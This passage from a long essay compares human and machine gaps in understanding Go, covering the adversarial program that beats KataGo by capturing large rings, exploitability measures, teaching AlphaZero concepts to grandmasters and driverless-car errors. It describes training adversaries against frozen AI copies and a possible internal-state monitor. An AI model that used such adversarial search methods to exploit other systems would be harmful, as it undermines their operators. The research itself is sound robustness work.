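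The doughnut board is a better test of adaptation. It has no edges or corners, so players can't use them to make eyes with fewer stones, and most of what they know about openings is useless. A ladder would never reach an edge and would eventually come back round towards the stones that started it. A strong player could work these things out before her first game. KataGo's network has no input to represent that the left side of the board touches the right. Programmers could rewrite the rules its search follows, but the network guiding the search would still favour corners that no longer exist. In First Capture Go, the network would still estimate who will control more of the board.

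A defender of the program can reply that its training method adapts very well. AlphaZero's developers used one method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and a network trained from scratch on a doughnut board might soon outplay any human. But that training would use nothing from the network that understood ordinary Go, if it did understand it. Lake and colleagues asked what a player can carry over from the old game, though they did not measure this in people either. A professional might lose much of her advantage on a board without corners, but she would presumably still know what eyes are for.

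### Recognising an unfamiliar position

A player has to notice that her usual judgement may not apply before she can slow down in a strange position or avoid it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances doesn't show when its judgement may be unreliable. The estimate may be 50% in a quiet, even position or in a huge fight that the program can't judge, and it can be 99% even when a ring is about to die.

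KataGo's developers know more about where it is unreliable than can be learned from its estimates. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an account of training KataGo on one exceptionally hard Go problem, describes large fights and unusual shapes as weaknesses of modern programs. The developers weren't sure at first that a program could learn the problem well.

Training a network to predict its own errors might help with some of these weaknesses, but if the examples come from self-play, few will contain rings, and the opponent will seldom punish mistakes about them. The network would learn that its judgement is reliable in positions that look like easy wins. Comparing several programs would not have exposed this gap either. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that MiniGo misjudged his test positions as badly as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo did.

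The network's internal values might provide better evidence that a position is unfamiliar. When Wang and colleagues closed a ring by changing one stone, some of KataGo's internal values changed sharply across the whole board. A monitor trained on those values might be able to recognise such positions and trigger a deeper search or a request for a human opinion. But it would have to generalise to shapes that nobody had yet thought of, or it would only fix another known weakness.

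Language models can be overconfident as well. Chen and colleagues chose positions in which KataGo estimated the better move's winning chance at between 30% and 70%, but LoGos gave most moves a chance close to 0% or 100%. Almost half of the winning chances in its extra training data were below 1% or above 99%, and it seems to have learned to give extreme answers regardless of the position.

People only partly recognise when their judgement of a position may be wrong. Professionals are often cautious in a complicated fight, but for decades they were confident that the early 3-3 invasion was bad. It is easier to doubt a judgement about an unfamiliar shape than one that everyone shares. A program that was cautious about unfamiliar shapes but overconfident in its habitual judgements would be human-like in this respect, though not ideal.

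### Learning from one loss

An experienced player who loses a large ring of stones to a trick may learn from that one game how to defend the next ring. She can trace the loss back to when the ring could still escape, see that it lacked two eyes, and apply the same idea to rings of other sizes. KataGo's network does not change while it plays, so it can lose the same way in later games.

Further training changes the network, but a single game has little effect. Daniel Filan's *Challenge* (2021) invited people to learn everything that the best Go program knows. One commenter said that the only trace of a lost game may be a slight change to one number in the network. Fixing a known gap therefore takes many games. To teach KataGo the hard problem, Jane Street's developers had it play against itself from positions in the problem and in people's attempted solutions, without telling it which moves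 people thought were best.

The number of games a program learns from matters less than what it can do afterwards. A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes a hypothetical program that loses to a ring in the top left corner and learns to guard against rings there. The attacker then moves to the top right, and by the time the program has learned to defend that corner, it has forgotten how to defend the first. KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence were less simple, but it did learn to beat each attack, and then it lost to a variation.

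Learning slowly doesn't prove that someone understands less. A student who needed a thousand games to grasp ladders may understand them as well as one who needed a single lesson. It is also unfair to compare a network that starts from random settings with experienced players, who already know what surrounding and escaping mean before they see the trick. Lake and colleagues guessed that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life, far fewer than the 4.2 million in KataGo's main 2019 run. But KataGo had already trained on those millions of games when it faced its first adversary, and what it had learned about eyes and capturing races did not let it generalise from one ring to the next.

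### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A program could teach us more than better calculation only if it had useful concepts that people lack but can learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such concepts to four chess grandmasters.

They first collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with weaker ones. They then looked for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the network's internal values, that distinguished the chosen line from the weaker ones. Unlike McGrath and colleagues' probes, this method did not start with a concept that people had already named.

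The researchers then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another network got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of it. To test whether it was new, they tried to rebuild its direction from patterns in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, then from patterns in the same number of positions from human games. A concept counted as new only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. Passing this test makes a concept likely to be unusual in human play, but doesn't prove that no player has ever had it.

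Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* gives the scores.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

With four puzzles per concept, each player faced only 12 or 16 puzzles at a time. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Together, the four went from about 13 correct out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so players may have learned to guess its style.

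Their comments suggest that they learned more than that. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a black pawn could drive it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The detour provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, which made a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn was clever. Other players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles but chose something else. The researchers suspect that these players preferred more familiar ideas.

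### New words and discovered motifs

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names or definitions for the concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for such concepts. AlphaGo's move 37 may have come from a general pattern that nobody has yet identified, and players would find such a pattern hard to discuss without a name.

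A new word can also prevent a false assumption. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a value inside a language model that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers called it the "sentiment neuron", which made it easy to assume that it matched the human idea of sentiment. Similarly, if researchers had given KataGo's count of liberties a different name from the start, they might have asked sooner where it differs from a player's count.

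Hewitt and colleagues point out how awkward it would be to talk about buildings without the word "house", though they accept that people can often describe a new concept in a longer phrase. Critics can therefore argue that existing words are enough. Hewitt and colleagues taught new words to language models, such as one for the length of an answer, but didn't test whether people can learn a game program's concepts this way. Go players already coin terms readily. Their name for the AlphaGo joseki refers to a sequence of moves, which a player can memorise without knowing what makes it good.

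In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) start with concepts that people can state in words. They ask a language model to propose a motif, such as having fewer stones in weak groups than the opponent, and to write it as a short function that returns true or false for any position. They keep the motif if it is true more often in winning positions than in losing ones and doesn't largely repeat another. To explain a move, they select motifs that tend to hold after it but not after a weaker alternative.

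Their test uses 24 new positions for each move. Eight follow the better move and keep its advantage, eight follow the weaker move, and eight follow the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. A motif's score is its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best result in Go, averaging 0.314 with this method and 0.159 when the researchers simply asked it for motifs. The simpler approach often produced motifs that depended on stones at particular points and did not carry over to other positions.

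Even 0.314 is low, since a function that answered at random would average about 0.35. It would be right about half the time in each group and somewhat less often in the worst one. A real motif can do worse because positions in the same group are often similar, so it may be wrong about nearly all of them. In chess, 15 titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the discovered motifs in 59.9% of their choices, a margin small enough to be chance.

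Press and Golubev don't claim that their motifs reproduce the program's reasoning. A motif can help a student even if it doesn't, just as a teacher's explanation can. But the method uses KataGo's evaluations to determine which Go positions count as winning, so it can pass on KataGo's mistakes about rings.

### Knowing everything the best Go program knows

Meeting Filan's challenge requires far more than learning a few concepts. Someone who met it could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to a new strategy, such as an opponent copying all its moves on the opposite side of the board. They could also write a program that played the same way without copying the network's numbers.

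Many readers thought this impossible. One, interstice, suggested that much of the program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no shorter description of the weights. Another pointed out that two equally strong programs trained from different random settings will often choose different moves, so some of what a program does has no reason behind it that a person could learn. Filan thought it would take a massive effort, but doubted that the program had simply memorised a huge list of rules.

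They also disagreed about what it means for a program to know something. One commenter compared AlphaZero's knowledge of Go to a dog's knowledge of running. Nobody could put all of a dog's skill into words, but people can still learn a lot about how dogs run. Another commenter, Nisan, proposed the more modest goal of compressing the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals. The course could leave out anything arbitrary and explain the rest with concepts professionals already have.

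Such a course would also need to cover what the program gets wrong. Filan issued the challenge in May 2021, about a year and a half before Wang and colleagues announced that their adversary could beat KataGo. Anyone who had known beforehand how KataGo judges whether a group is safe could have predicted that it would lose large rings of stones.

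## Whether human gaps and machine gaps can be compared

### The sceptics' argument and the reply

After news of Pelrine's wins in early 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *David beats Go-liath* that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood Go or relied partly on massive data "without true depth". He had especially wondered how well it would cope with strange styles of play outside its training. He took the wins as confirmation that nobody can be sure such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances, however good they look. He added that "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a network, not the depth of its concepts.

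Marcus also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had worked with Wang and Gleave on the attack. Russell told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". This claim is narrower than Marcus's, because a program could understand a good deal and still fall short of superhuman intelligence if ordinary people did better at something important.

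A reader pointed out in a comment under Marcus's post that AlphaGo had also exposed blind spots in human players, who had them because they had only ever played other humans. The reader compared self-play to the evolution of moose, which grew huge antlers to defeat other moose and became easier prey because of the weight. Centuries of games between people could have had a similar effect, since players don't lose games because of a weakness that every opponent shares.

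The comment suggests a general reply to the sceptics, the argument from mutual gaps:

1. Programs misjudge some positions that amateurs judge correctly.
2. People, including professionals, misjudge some positions that programs judge correctly.
3. If any gap rules out understanding, neither programs nor people understand Go.
4. If a gap can coexist with understanding, the programs' failure with rings does not by itself show that they lack it.

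So the failure shows either that nobody understands Go or less than the sceptics claim.

The first premise needs some care, because people would also make some of a program's worst mistakes. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) discusses famous problems whose solution is a brilliant tactical move that a network rates as almost impossible. Most amateurs would miss it too, and even after seeing the answer they find the program's choice reasonable. To find mistakes that people wouldn't make, the researchers slightly altered positions from real games. In at least 58% of the games they selected, they found a position that ordinary players could handle better than the program. This result and the rings are good support for the first premise. The overturned openings are part of the evidence for the second, but that evidence relies on a program's judgment.

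The argument's weak point is the step from its premises to its conclusion. A sceptic can accept all four premises and still hold that only some gaps rule out understanding. The argument works against someone who treats any loss to an amateur as proof that a program doesn't understand Go, but not against someone who thinks misjudging a capture is a special kind of failure.

### Whether capture is more basic than the opening

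KataGo's mistake seems elementary and the professionals' mistake advanced because of the order in which people learn Go. Beginners learn to capture stones in their first lesson, partly because the rules define capture and a teacher can show it with five stones, while the value of an early 3-3 invasion is a question for experts. Programs learn in a different order, and some that already beat professionals still misread ladders, which human beginners meet early on.

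A better test is which judgements depend on others. Stones surround territory only if they survive, so every estimate of territory depends on judging which groups will live. But a player can judge a capturing race without any opinion about the opening. In this sense capture is more basic, and mistakes about it can do more damage. Misjudging a large group can change who owns half the board, while a weaker opening move often lowers the chance of winning by only a few percentage points.

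However, KataGo usually judges correctly which groups are safe, since it could not beat professionals otherwise, and its search applies the rules exactly. It fails to predict, many moves ahead, that an opponent can capture a large ring of stones. This is a narrow failure with a basic concept, while the professionals had a broader failure in weighing two advanced ones, territory and influence, and that difference is not enough to determine which gap is larger.

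The sceptic still has reason to worry more about KataGo's failure with rings than about the professionals' mistake. Professionals who undervalued the 3-3 invasion knew what a corner and a wall were worth in many other positions, but weighed them wrongly in this one. KataGo's failure suggests that it may lack a player's concept of a liberty even when it counts liberties correctly. That would be a serious finding about one concept, but it wouldn't show that KataGo understands nothing else about Go.

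Comparisons can also go wrong by measuring programs against an inflated idea of human competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of it. The comparison based on rings avoids it, because real amateurs defend them almost every time. But the bias may explain why people describe a professional's outdated opening as a matter of style and a program's blunder as a lack of understanding.

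### Searching for weaknesses in a frozen opponent

Wang's team went looking for KataGo's weaknesses. Gleave told Marcus in November 2022 that a position the researchers built by hand had already convinced them the program had major blind spots. Their adversary program then played against an unchanging copy of KataGo for as long as they wanted. Researchers can't test a human professional this way, because a professional remembers earlier games, gets tired and can refuse to play.

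People found the known human gaps differently, when programs happened to play better moves in ordinary openings. No one has searched millions of games for the strangest position that a professional would misplay. A count of known gaps would therefore reflect how hard people have looked as well as how many gaps there are.

Wang and colleagues point out that on the board their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. But it consulted KataGo's network to predict replies, which no human opponent could do. Pelrine had no such help during his games, so this advantage explains how the researchers found the weakness but not why it exists.

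A discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reversed the comparison, using the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as the example. The post's author said that if a computer found a flaw in one of Carlsen's openings and a player used it to beat him, the player would have won fairly. A commenter doubted that the win would still count as the attacker's if the attacker could question a simulator of Carlsen millions of times. The author replied that the attacker would still have to memorise something compact and apply it at the board, which is no different from learning from a human trainer.

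Suppose the simulator returned Carlsen to exactly the same state after every game. He could fall for the same trick a thousand times, and each loss would help the attacker refine it. Searching this way would probably find weaknesses that nobody knows about. The author expected them to be ones that only another top grandmaster could exploit, unlike a trick that lets a novice-level program beat KataGo. That is a plausible guess, but no such simulator exists to test it.

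One objection is that the real Carlsen would look for an answer after losing once, so a frozen copy lacks part of what makes him strong. KataGo's network normally stays the same between games, so the frozen copy is the program people actually play. The ability to adapt is a real human advantage, but the comparison is still fair to people who cite the rings. Tseng's team gave KataGo nine chances to learn from its losses, and it still lost to a new variation. People don't always adapt either, because they must first notice a mistake. Professionals misjudged the 3-3 invasion for generations because their opponents did not punish the mistake.

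Experiments on simpler tasks have come closer to giving an adversary a fixed copy of a person to train against. Dezfouli and two co-authors (2020) fitted neural networks to people's recorded choices, then trained adversaries against those networks. The adversaries could steer people's behaviour in all three tasks: choosing between options, holding back a response and making a social decision. People therefore have weaknesses that an automated search can find and exploit. But these were short laboratory tasks, not skills the participants had practised for years.

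Images provide similar evidence. Small changes to a picture can make a vision program misidentify it while people notice nothing. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes an experiment in which the changes had to fool programs that received the picture through a model of the human retina. To make these programs label a cat as a dog, the changes had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also tended to call it a dog. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that changes designed to mislead networks shifted people's judgements, but affected machines far more. People and programs therefore share some weaknesses, though not to the same degree. None of these experiments shows an expert with plenty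 of time making an error as large as KataGo's.

### Why ratings and handicaps break down

Go players already have a scale for comparing strength. The Elo system, which chess players also use, gives each player a rating *r* and predicts the chance that A beats B from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_A-r_B)/400}}$$

The ring adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which should put its rating about 620 points above KataGo's. KataGo at that setting should be rated far above any amateur, and an amateur who beats the adversary should be rated above the adversary.

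No set of numbers can satisfy all three results. Going round the circle, the differences have to cancel:

$$(r_{\text{adversary}}-r_{\text{KataGo}})+(r_{\text{KataGo}}-r_{\text{amateur}})+(r_{\text{amateur}}-r_{\text{adversary}})=0$$

Yet each difference has to be positive, because each player usually beats the next. Mathematicians call results like these non-transitive, as in rock–paper–scissors.

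The same program can look like a professional or a beginner, depending on its opponent. A member of Wang's team gave an example in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. A player who won that often against the top-ranked human, then rated 3828, would be rated about 3245 and rank among the world's best 250 players. But the researcher, a self-described weak amateur, could beat the adversary.

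Handicap results are also hard to compare. Pelrine won after giving a customised KataGo nine stones in early 2023, while Shin Jin-seo needed two stones from KataGo to win his match in July 2026. On a single scale, these results would make Pelrine, an amateur, eleven stones stronger than Shin, the top-ranked human. Shin faced a newer version of KataGo, more than three years later, but that can't account for such a large gap. Pelrine was exploiting one weakness, whereas Shin was playing ordinary Go.

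Ratings remain useful for predicting the results of ordinary games, in which players rarely rely on a particular opponent's weakness. But a rating combines all of a player's strengths and weaknesses into one number, so it cannot show where a gap is or how bad it is.

### Points lost per move

Scoring individual moves avoids some of this, because a move can lose points whoever the opponent is. Suppose that positions of type *s* make up a share *d*(*s*) of all the positions a player faces, and that the player loses an average of ℓ(*s*) points in each. The average loss per move is

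$$L = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s)$$

A player's average loss per move depends on how common each type of position is and how badly the player handles it. Suppose two players each make 75 moves a game. The first misjudges a common opening and loses one point in every game, or 0.013 points per move. The second loses a ring of 40 stones once in 1,000 games. The player loses one point for each captured stone and the opponent gains one, so the loss is at least 80 points. Averaged over all the games, that is about 0.001 points per move, so the first player's gap looks about 12 times as large.

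If opponents learn the trick and use it in every game, the second player's average loss rises to about 1.07 points per move, which is 80 times the first player's. The rise comes entirely from the change in positions, since both players are the same as before. An average taken from normal games is useful to someone who wants a strong training partner, but it is a poor guide for someone who expects opponents to look for weaknesses.

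### The best possible opponent

Game theorists remove the dependence on ordinary games by considering the worst case. The exploitability of a fixed way of playing, written π, is

$$\varepsilon(\pi)=\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi)-v^{*}$$

where σ is any strategy an opponent might choose, *u* is that opponent's average result against π, and *v*\* is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, then *v*\* is one half. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero, and the maximum is 0.5.

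Calculating exploitability exactly would require following the whole tree of possible games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an opponent to do as well as it can against the fixed player. In small games, their estimates approached the true value, and in a larger one their opponent learned to exploit an AlphaZero program. In a game as large as Go, this method gives only a minimum, because a better opponent might win more. On the assumptions above, the ring adversary's wins put KataGo's exploitability at 0.473 or more with 4,096 visits and at 0.22 or more with ten million.

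Measured in wins, exploitability shows that both people and KataGo are far from perfect, but it hardly distinguishes between them. KataGo beats professionals in nearly every even game, so the best possible opponent would too, and a professional's exploitability must also be close to 0.5, as must a beginner's.

Measuring the gaps in points would separate them better. Shin's match suggests that KataGo is about two stones, or 18 points, stronger than he is. KataGo can easily lose 80 points when a ring of its stones is captured. But KataGo was playing well in general against Shin, while the ring adversary had trained against one fixed target. An opponent trained the same way against a fixed copy of Shin might gain far more than 18 points. No such copy exists, so 18 points is only a weak lower limit on the human gap.

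Tseng and colleagues propose another measure, the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games. This separates programs that take little computation to beat from those that take a lot, but it also depends on what the attacker is allowed to see. Someone with a complete copy of a program could win half the games without any training, by having the copy play against the original. For people, the measure could be hours of preparation, though a human rival who spends months preparing usually becomes stronger in general too.

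### Blunders that an ordinary player would avoid

Tseng and colleagues also define a standard that compares programs with people directly. It assumes an observer who knows everything about the position and may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is "human-robust" if the observer can find no moment when doing this would consistently lead to a substantially better result. In Go, a better result most plainly means winning a game that the program would have lost.

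The person doesn't have to notice that the program needs help, because the observer chooses the moment. But the person gets no hint about the right move and cannot see what happened after the program's mistake. The person must also succeed intentionally. Tseng and colleagues give the example of beginners who rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but may accidentally prevent an opponent from using the stones later. Once the beginners learn that the stones are dead, they will stop capturing them and lose the protection. Requiring intent makes the standard a better test of understanding, because right moves made for bad reasons don't count.

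The standard also applies only to a particular set of opponents. Otherwise a program would fail because of an imaginary opponent that beat it but resigned whenever it detected a human move. Against opponents that a researcher could train at reasonable cost, none of the programs Tseng's team tested met the standard, because they lost through mistakes an amateur would have avoided.

People fail the same test when the roles are reversed, since KataGo could take over from a professional at many points in an even game and consistently do better. That supports the argument from mutual gaps, but it doesn't make the two failures equal. Either side fails if the other could improve on its result, so playing one type of position badly counts the same as playing a hundred badly. The test is more useful for deciding whether to replace people with a program. A program that passes makes no mistakes that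 a competent person would have avoided, while one that merely wins more often may make some.

### Measuring both against perfect play

A complete solution would provide a neutral standard for judging the moves of both people and programs. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a solver can identify the best moves. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangle, which removes it and everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

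Kong and colleagues trained some programs by self-play, as AlphaZero was, and others the same way but with an added reward for agreeing with the solver's moves. For each game and type of training, they checked 60 games that a program played against itself.

| Game | Best moves, self-play only | Perfect games | Best moves, with solver's help | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
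| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

In Connect Four, the program that learned only from self-play usually made its first mistake within the first two moves. From positions reached by random moves, it chose a best move in only 33 of 56 cases. On the two rectangular Chomp boards, it got the first move wrong in every game. These were much smaller projects than KataGo, but they show that a program can learn to play well from self-play without learning to play perfectly. The network did much better on the rectangular boards with the solver's help, so it was capable of learning the right moves but had not learned them from self-play.

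The result was different on square Chomp boards. In sample games on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, the program made the right move whenever it could win. The first player can win on any square board with a simple rule: take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, then copy each of the opponent's moves in the row onto the column, and vice versa. Nobody knows an equally simple rule for all rectangles. The program may have learned the copying rule or something that gives the same moves. Its failure on boards one column away from square is no evidence against this, because the rule doesn't apply there. A person who knew only that rule would also play perfectly on square boards and badly on most rectangles.

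Kong and colleagues did not test people. If someone did, the solver could score people and machines on the same positions without favouring either. The percentage of best moves would still not separate slips from gaps in understanding, so the researchers would also need to group the mistakes by type and see which ones remained with more thinking time.

Nobody has a solver for a full Go board. KataGo Opening Books' *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* describes the closest thing, a very deep but incomplete analysis of the 7 by 7 board. For decades, most published solutions agreed that Black wins by nine points under Japanese scoring, which counts surrounded points and captured stones. They had missed a cut by White that appears to hold Black to eight points. Black can capture the cutting stone immediately, but the cut makes a later move more threatening. A program had found the critical lines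 by 2011, but it played them imperfectly, and later analysts seem not to have known about them.

This is better evidence of a human gap than an average over ordinary professional games, because the analysts had years to study a tiny board and the error remained. KataGo also misjudged a line, one in which neither side could safely attack the other, when it evaluated positions directly. The much deeper search that built the opening book corrected the mistake. Even now, the final result is not claimed to be certain.

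### A problem that both people and KataGo misjudged

The best candidate for a failure shared by humans and machines on a full board is problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, which many players consider the hardest problem in Go. Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the head of a leading Japanese Go school, compiled the book in 1713 for his best students, and he either composed the problem or collected it. Black moves first, and the solver has to find the score with best play on both sides. The position leads to enormous trades and races between huge groups, and an early choice may not matter until 100 moves later.

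People spent years on the problem and published books about it. They found several very strange moves, and their best line ended with Black winning by three points. According to Jane Street, all programs before late 2019 failed almost completely, including the then-current version of KataGo. The programs missed many of the key moves, and their general knowledge was not precise enough for fights that a single liberty could decide.

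KataGo's developers then trained it for a week, with about 70% of its games starting from positions in the problem. KataGo took most of the week to rediscover the oddest of the human moves. By the end, its analysis matched most of the surprising human tactics, but it had also found three new moves along the main line. With these, it predicted that White would win by one or two points.

Three amateurs continued the work, and their website, Igo Hatsuyôron 120, gives the result of training KataGo for 11 months. The main line now has 205 moves, and White wins by one point, or by two under a different assumption about how the position arose. KataGo found this line in under four months and kept to it for the other seven, although the amateurs repeatedly pushed it to explore alternatives. They call the result quite solid but accept that everyone may still have overlooked a crucial move.

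If the new answer is right, people had the wrong winner after centuries of study, and KataGo did even worse on the position before its special training. People had found the strange tactics but missed improvements within a long line, while KataGo at that stage missed the tactics entirely. After a week of training, KataGo corrected the human analysis, though most of its practice positions came from that analysis or from its own preferred lines. The new answer therefore relies mainly on KataGo's own analysis, although KataGo is one of the two sides being compared. Early human study of its moves seemed to support them, but that is weaker evidence than an exact solution.

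One misjudged problem does not establish a gap, but KataGo's developers had already noticed similar trouble in ordinary games. For people, the problem may show only how much calculation 205 moves require. The 7 by 7 board and the overturned openings are clearer cases of human gaps because the decisive moves come early.

### Giving both sides a fair test

Some failures result from how a test works and are poor evidence of what the test-taker knows. Firestone compares machines with babies, who drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity. Babies stare for longer when an object floats without support, as if surprised. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, the behaviour in a particular test.

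Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer, and each is useful in Go. The first is to give machines human limits. KataGo can examine thousands of positions before a move, so some of its advantage over people might come from speed. But Tseng and colleagues estimate that its December 2023 network plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits per move. Its advantage therefore can't come only from examining more positions than a person could, and its network also judges ordinary positions very well.

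The second is to give people the limits of machines. In one experiment, vision programs had given meaningless noise seemingly absurd labels, such as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". When people had to choose from the labels available to the programs, they agreed with the programs more often than chance. A similar test in Go would score people's games exactly as the board stood after both players passed. Some players who had spent years removing dead stones would surely fall for the passing trick. Unfamiliarity with the rule would explain their mistake better than KataGo's, because KataGo had trained under the rule it failed to apply.

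The third is to adapt the task to each side. Vision researchers had found that people recognise a cropped picture easily until it shrinks past a certain size, then fail abruptly, whereas programs got worse gradually. But those crops suited people. When tested on crops chosen for the programs, the programs failed abruptly too. For Go, this suggests searching equally hard for each side's worst positions before comparing the two sides. Testing professionals on rings and KataGo on old openings would only confirm what is already known.

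The ring failure survives these adjustments fairly well. KataGo receives the whole position, can choose any legal move, and has far more time to search than it needs against professionals. Since nothing here prevents it from showing what it knows, the failure probably lies in its competence. But Firestone's own example of a difference that survived shows the risk of going further and blaming the network's design. Nine vision networks had performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and researchers had blamed the one-way flow of information through the networks. A year later, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback connections might not be necessary for such tasks. A network may lack an ability because of its training, even if its design would allow it to learn it.

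### Tests that work for people

Even a fair score can mislead if it means something different for each side. Mancoridis and colleagues give a formal version of their argument that exams made for people may not suit programs. Let *f* be someone's interpretation of a concept, a function that says for every possible case whether the concept applies, and let *f*\* be the correct one. Call the set of interpretations that people actually hold *F*<sub>h</sub>. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of cases for which

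$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^{*}(x) \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^{*}$$

In other words, no human misunderstanding can get every question in the set right.

Suppose, to simplify, that people make only two mistakes about when a surrounded group is safe. Some think one eye is enough, and others think a long group is dead even with two eyes. A teacher could expose both mistakes with two positions, a small group with one eye and a long group with two. Any person who judged both correctly would have the right concept. A program that is wrong only about large rings would also pass, but it wouldn't share the concept, because the test can't detect its misunderstanding.

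The test works on programs only if every way they might misunderstand the concept is one that people share. KataGo's failure to save rings of stones shows that this condition does not hold. Its victories still predict that it will win other ordinary games, but they don't show that it can save a ring, as a human champion almost certainly could. A test made of rings also reveals little about how well a person understands the rest of the game, because every professional passes it, including those who misjudged the 3-3 invasion.

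Researchers could instead compare which positions each side gets wrong. Suppose a person and a program each judge 80 of 100 positions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right about 64 positions and both wrong about four, so they would agree in 68% of cases on whether a position was easy or hard for them. A measure called error consistency asks how far the actual agreement differs from this:

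$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{expected}}}{1-c_{\text{expected}}}$$

If a human and a Go program each judge 80 of 100 positions correctly, Cohen's κ measures how far their pattern of right and wrong answers matches beyond what chance would predict. If they miss the same 20 positions, κ is 1. If they miss 20 different ones each, both are right about only 60, and κ is −0.25. Their scores are equal in both cases, but in the second, each could correct all of the other's mistakes.

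This measure would show whether two sets of gaps are similar, but it would not rank them. The result would depend on which 100 positions the researchers choose. Go teachers can choose good positions for testing people because they have seen the same misunderstandings in thousands of students. Choosing positions for testing programs is harder, because each new adversary has so far added some that nobody had thought to include.

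## What human-like understanding of driving would mean

Driverless cars crash much less often than people do, but in ordinary traffic they have made mistakes around school buses, roadworks and police officers that few human drivers would make. Researchers did not need to train an adversary to find these mistakes, as they did to find the rings of stones that KataGo misjudges.

### What a driver knows besides how to steer

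After a few weeks, a learner may be able to hold a lane, keep a steady speed and brake smoothly, and still be unsafe alone in a city. She also has to know what the things on the road are and what they do. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that a stop sign on a school bus, or in the hand of a crossing guard, means something different from a stop sign on a post. A driver can stop at the post, look and go on, but at the bus she has to wait until the sign folds away, because children may be about to cross.

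Knowing what an object is includes knowing how it moves. In March 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit the back of a bus that bends in the middle. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cruise blamed a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. The car's laser sensor had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded that reading.

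A driver also has to work out what other people intend. In June 2022 another Cruise car began a left turn across traffic, then braked in the middle of the intersection because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car was going too fast to turn, and it hit the Cruise car. A person might also misread another driver's intentions, but would probably rule out a turn that no car could make at that speed.

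Rules are easier to apply when you know what they are for. A red light keeps two streams of traffic from meeting, so when an officer is doing the same job by hand, drivers follow the officer instead. A solid line keeps cars apart, but most drivers will carefully cross it to get round a fallen tree. No list of exceptions would cover every case. Marcus, who saw the same weakness in Go programs and driverless cars, gave the example of a parade in a 2016 interview, which he quotes in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*. He argued that people who have hardly ever seen a parade still know to stop and wait, whereas a car trained on individual pedestrians might not recognise the crowd.

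Finally, a driver has to know when to stop and ask, though stopping can also be a mistake. The IEEE Spectrum article describes driverless cars that stopped when they could not resolve a situation and then blocked streets and emergency vehicles.

### An officer at a closed lane

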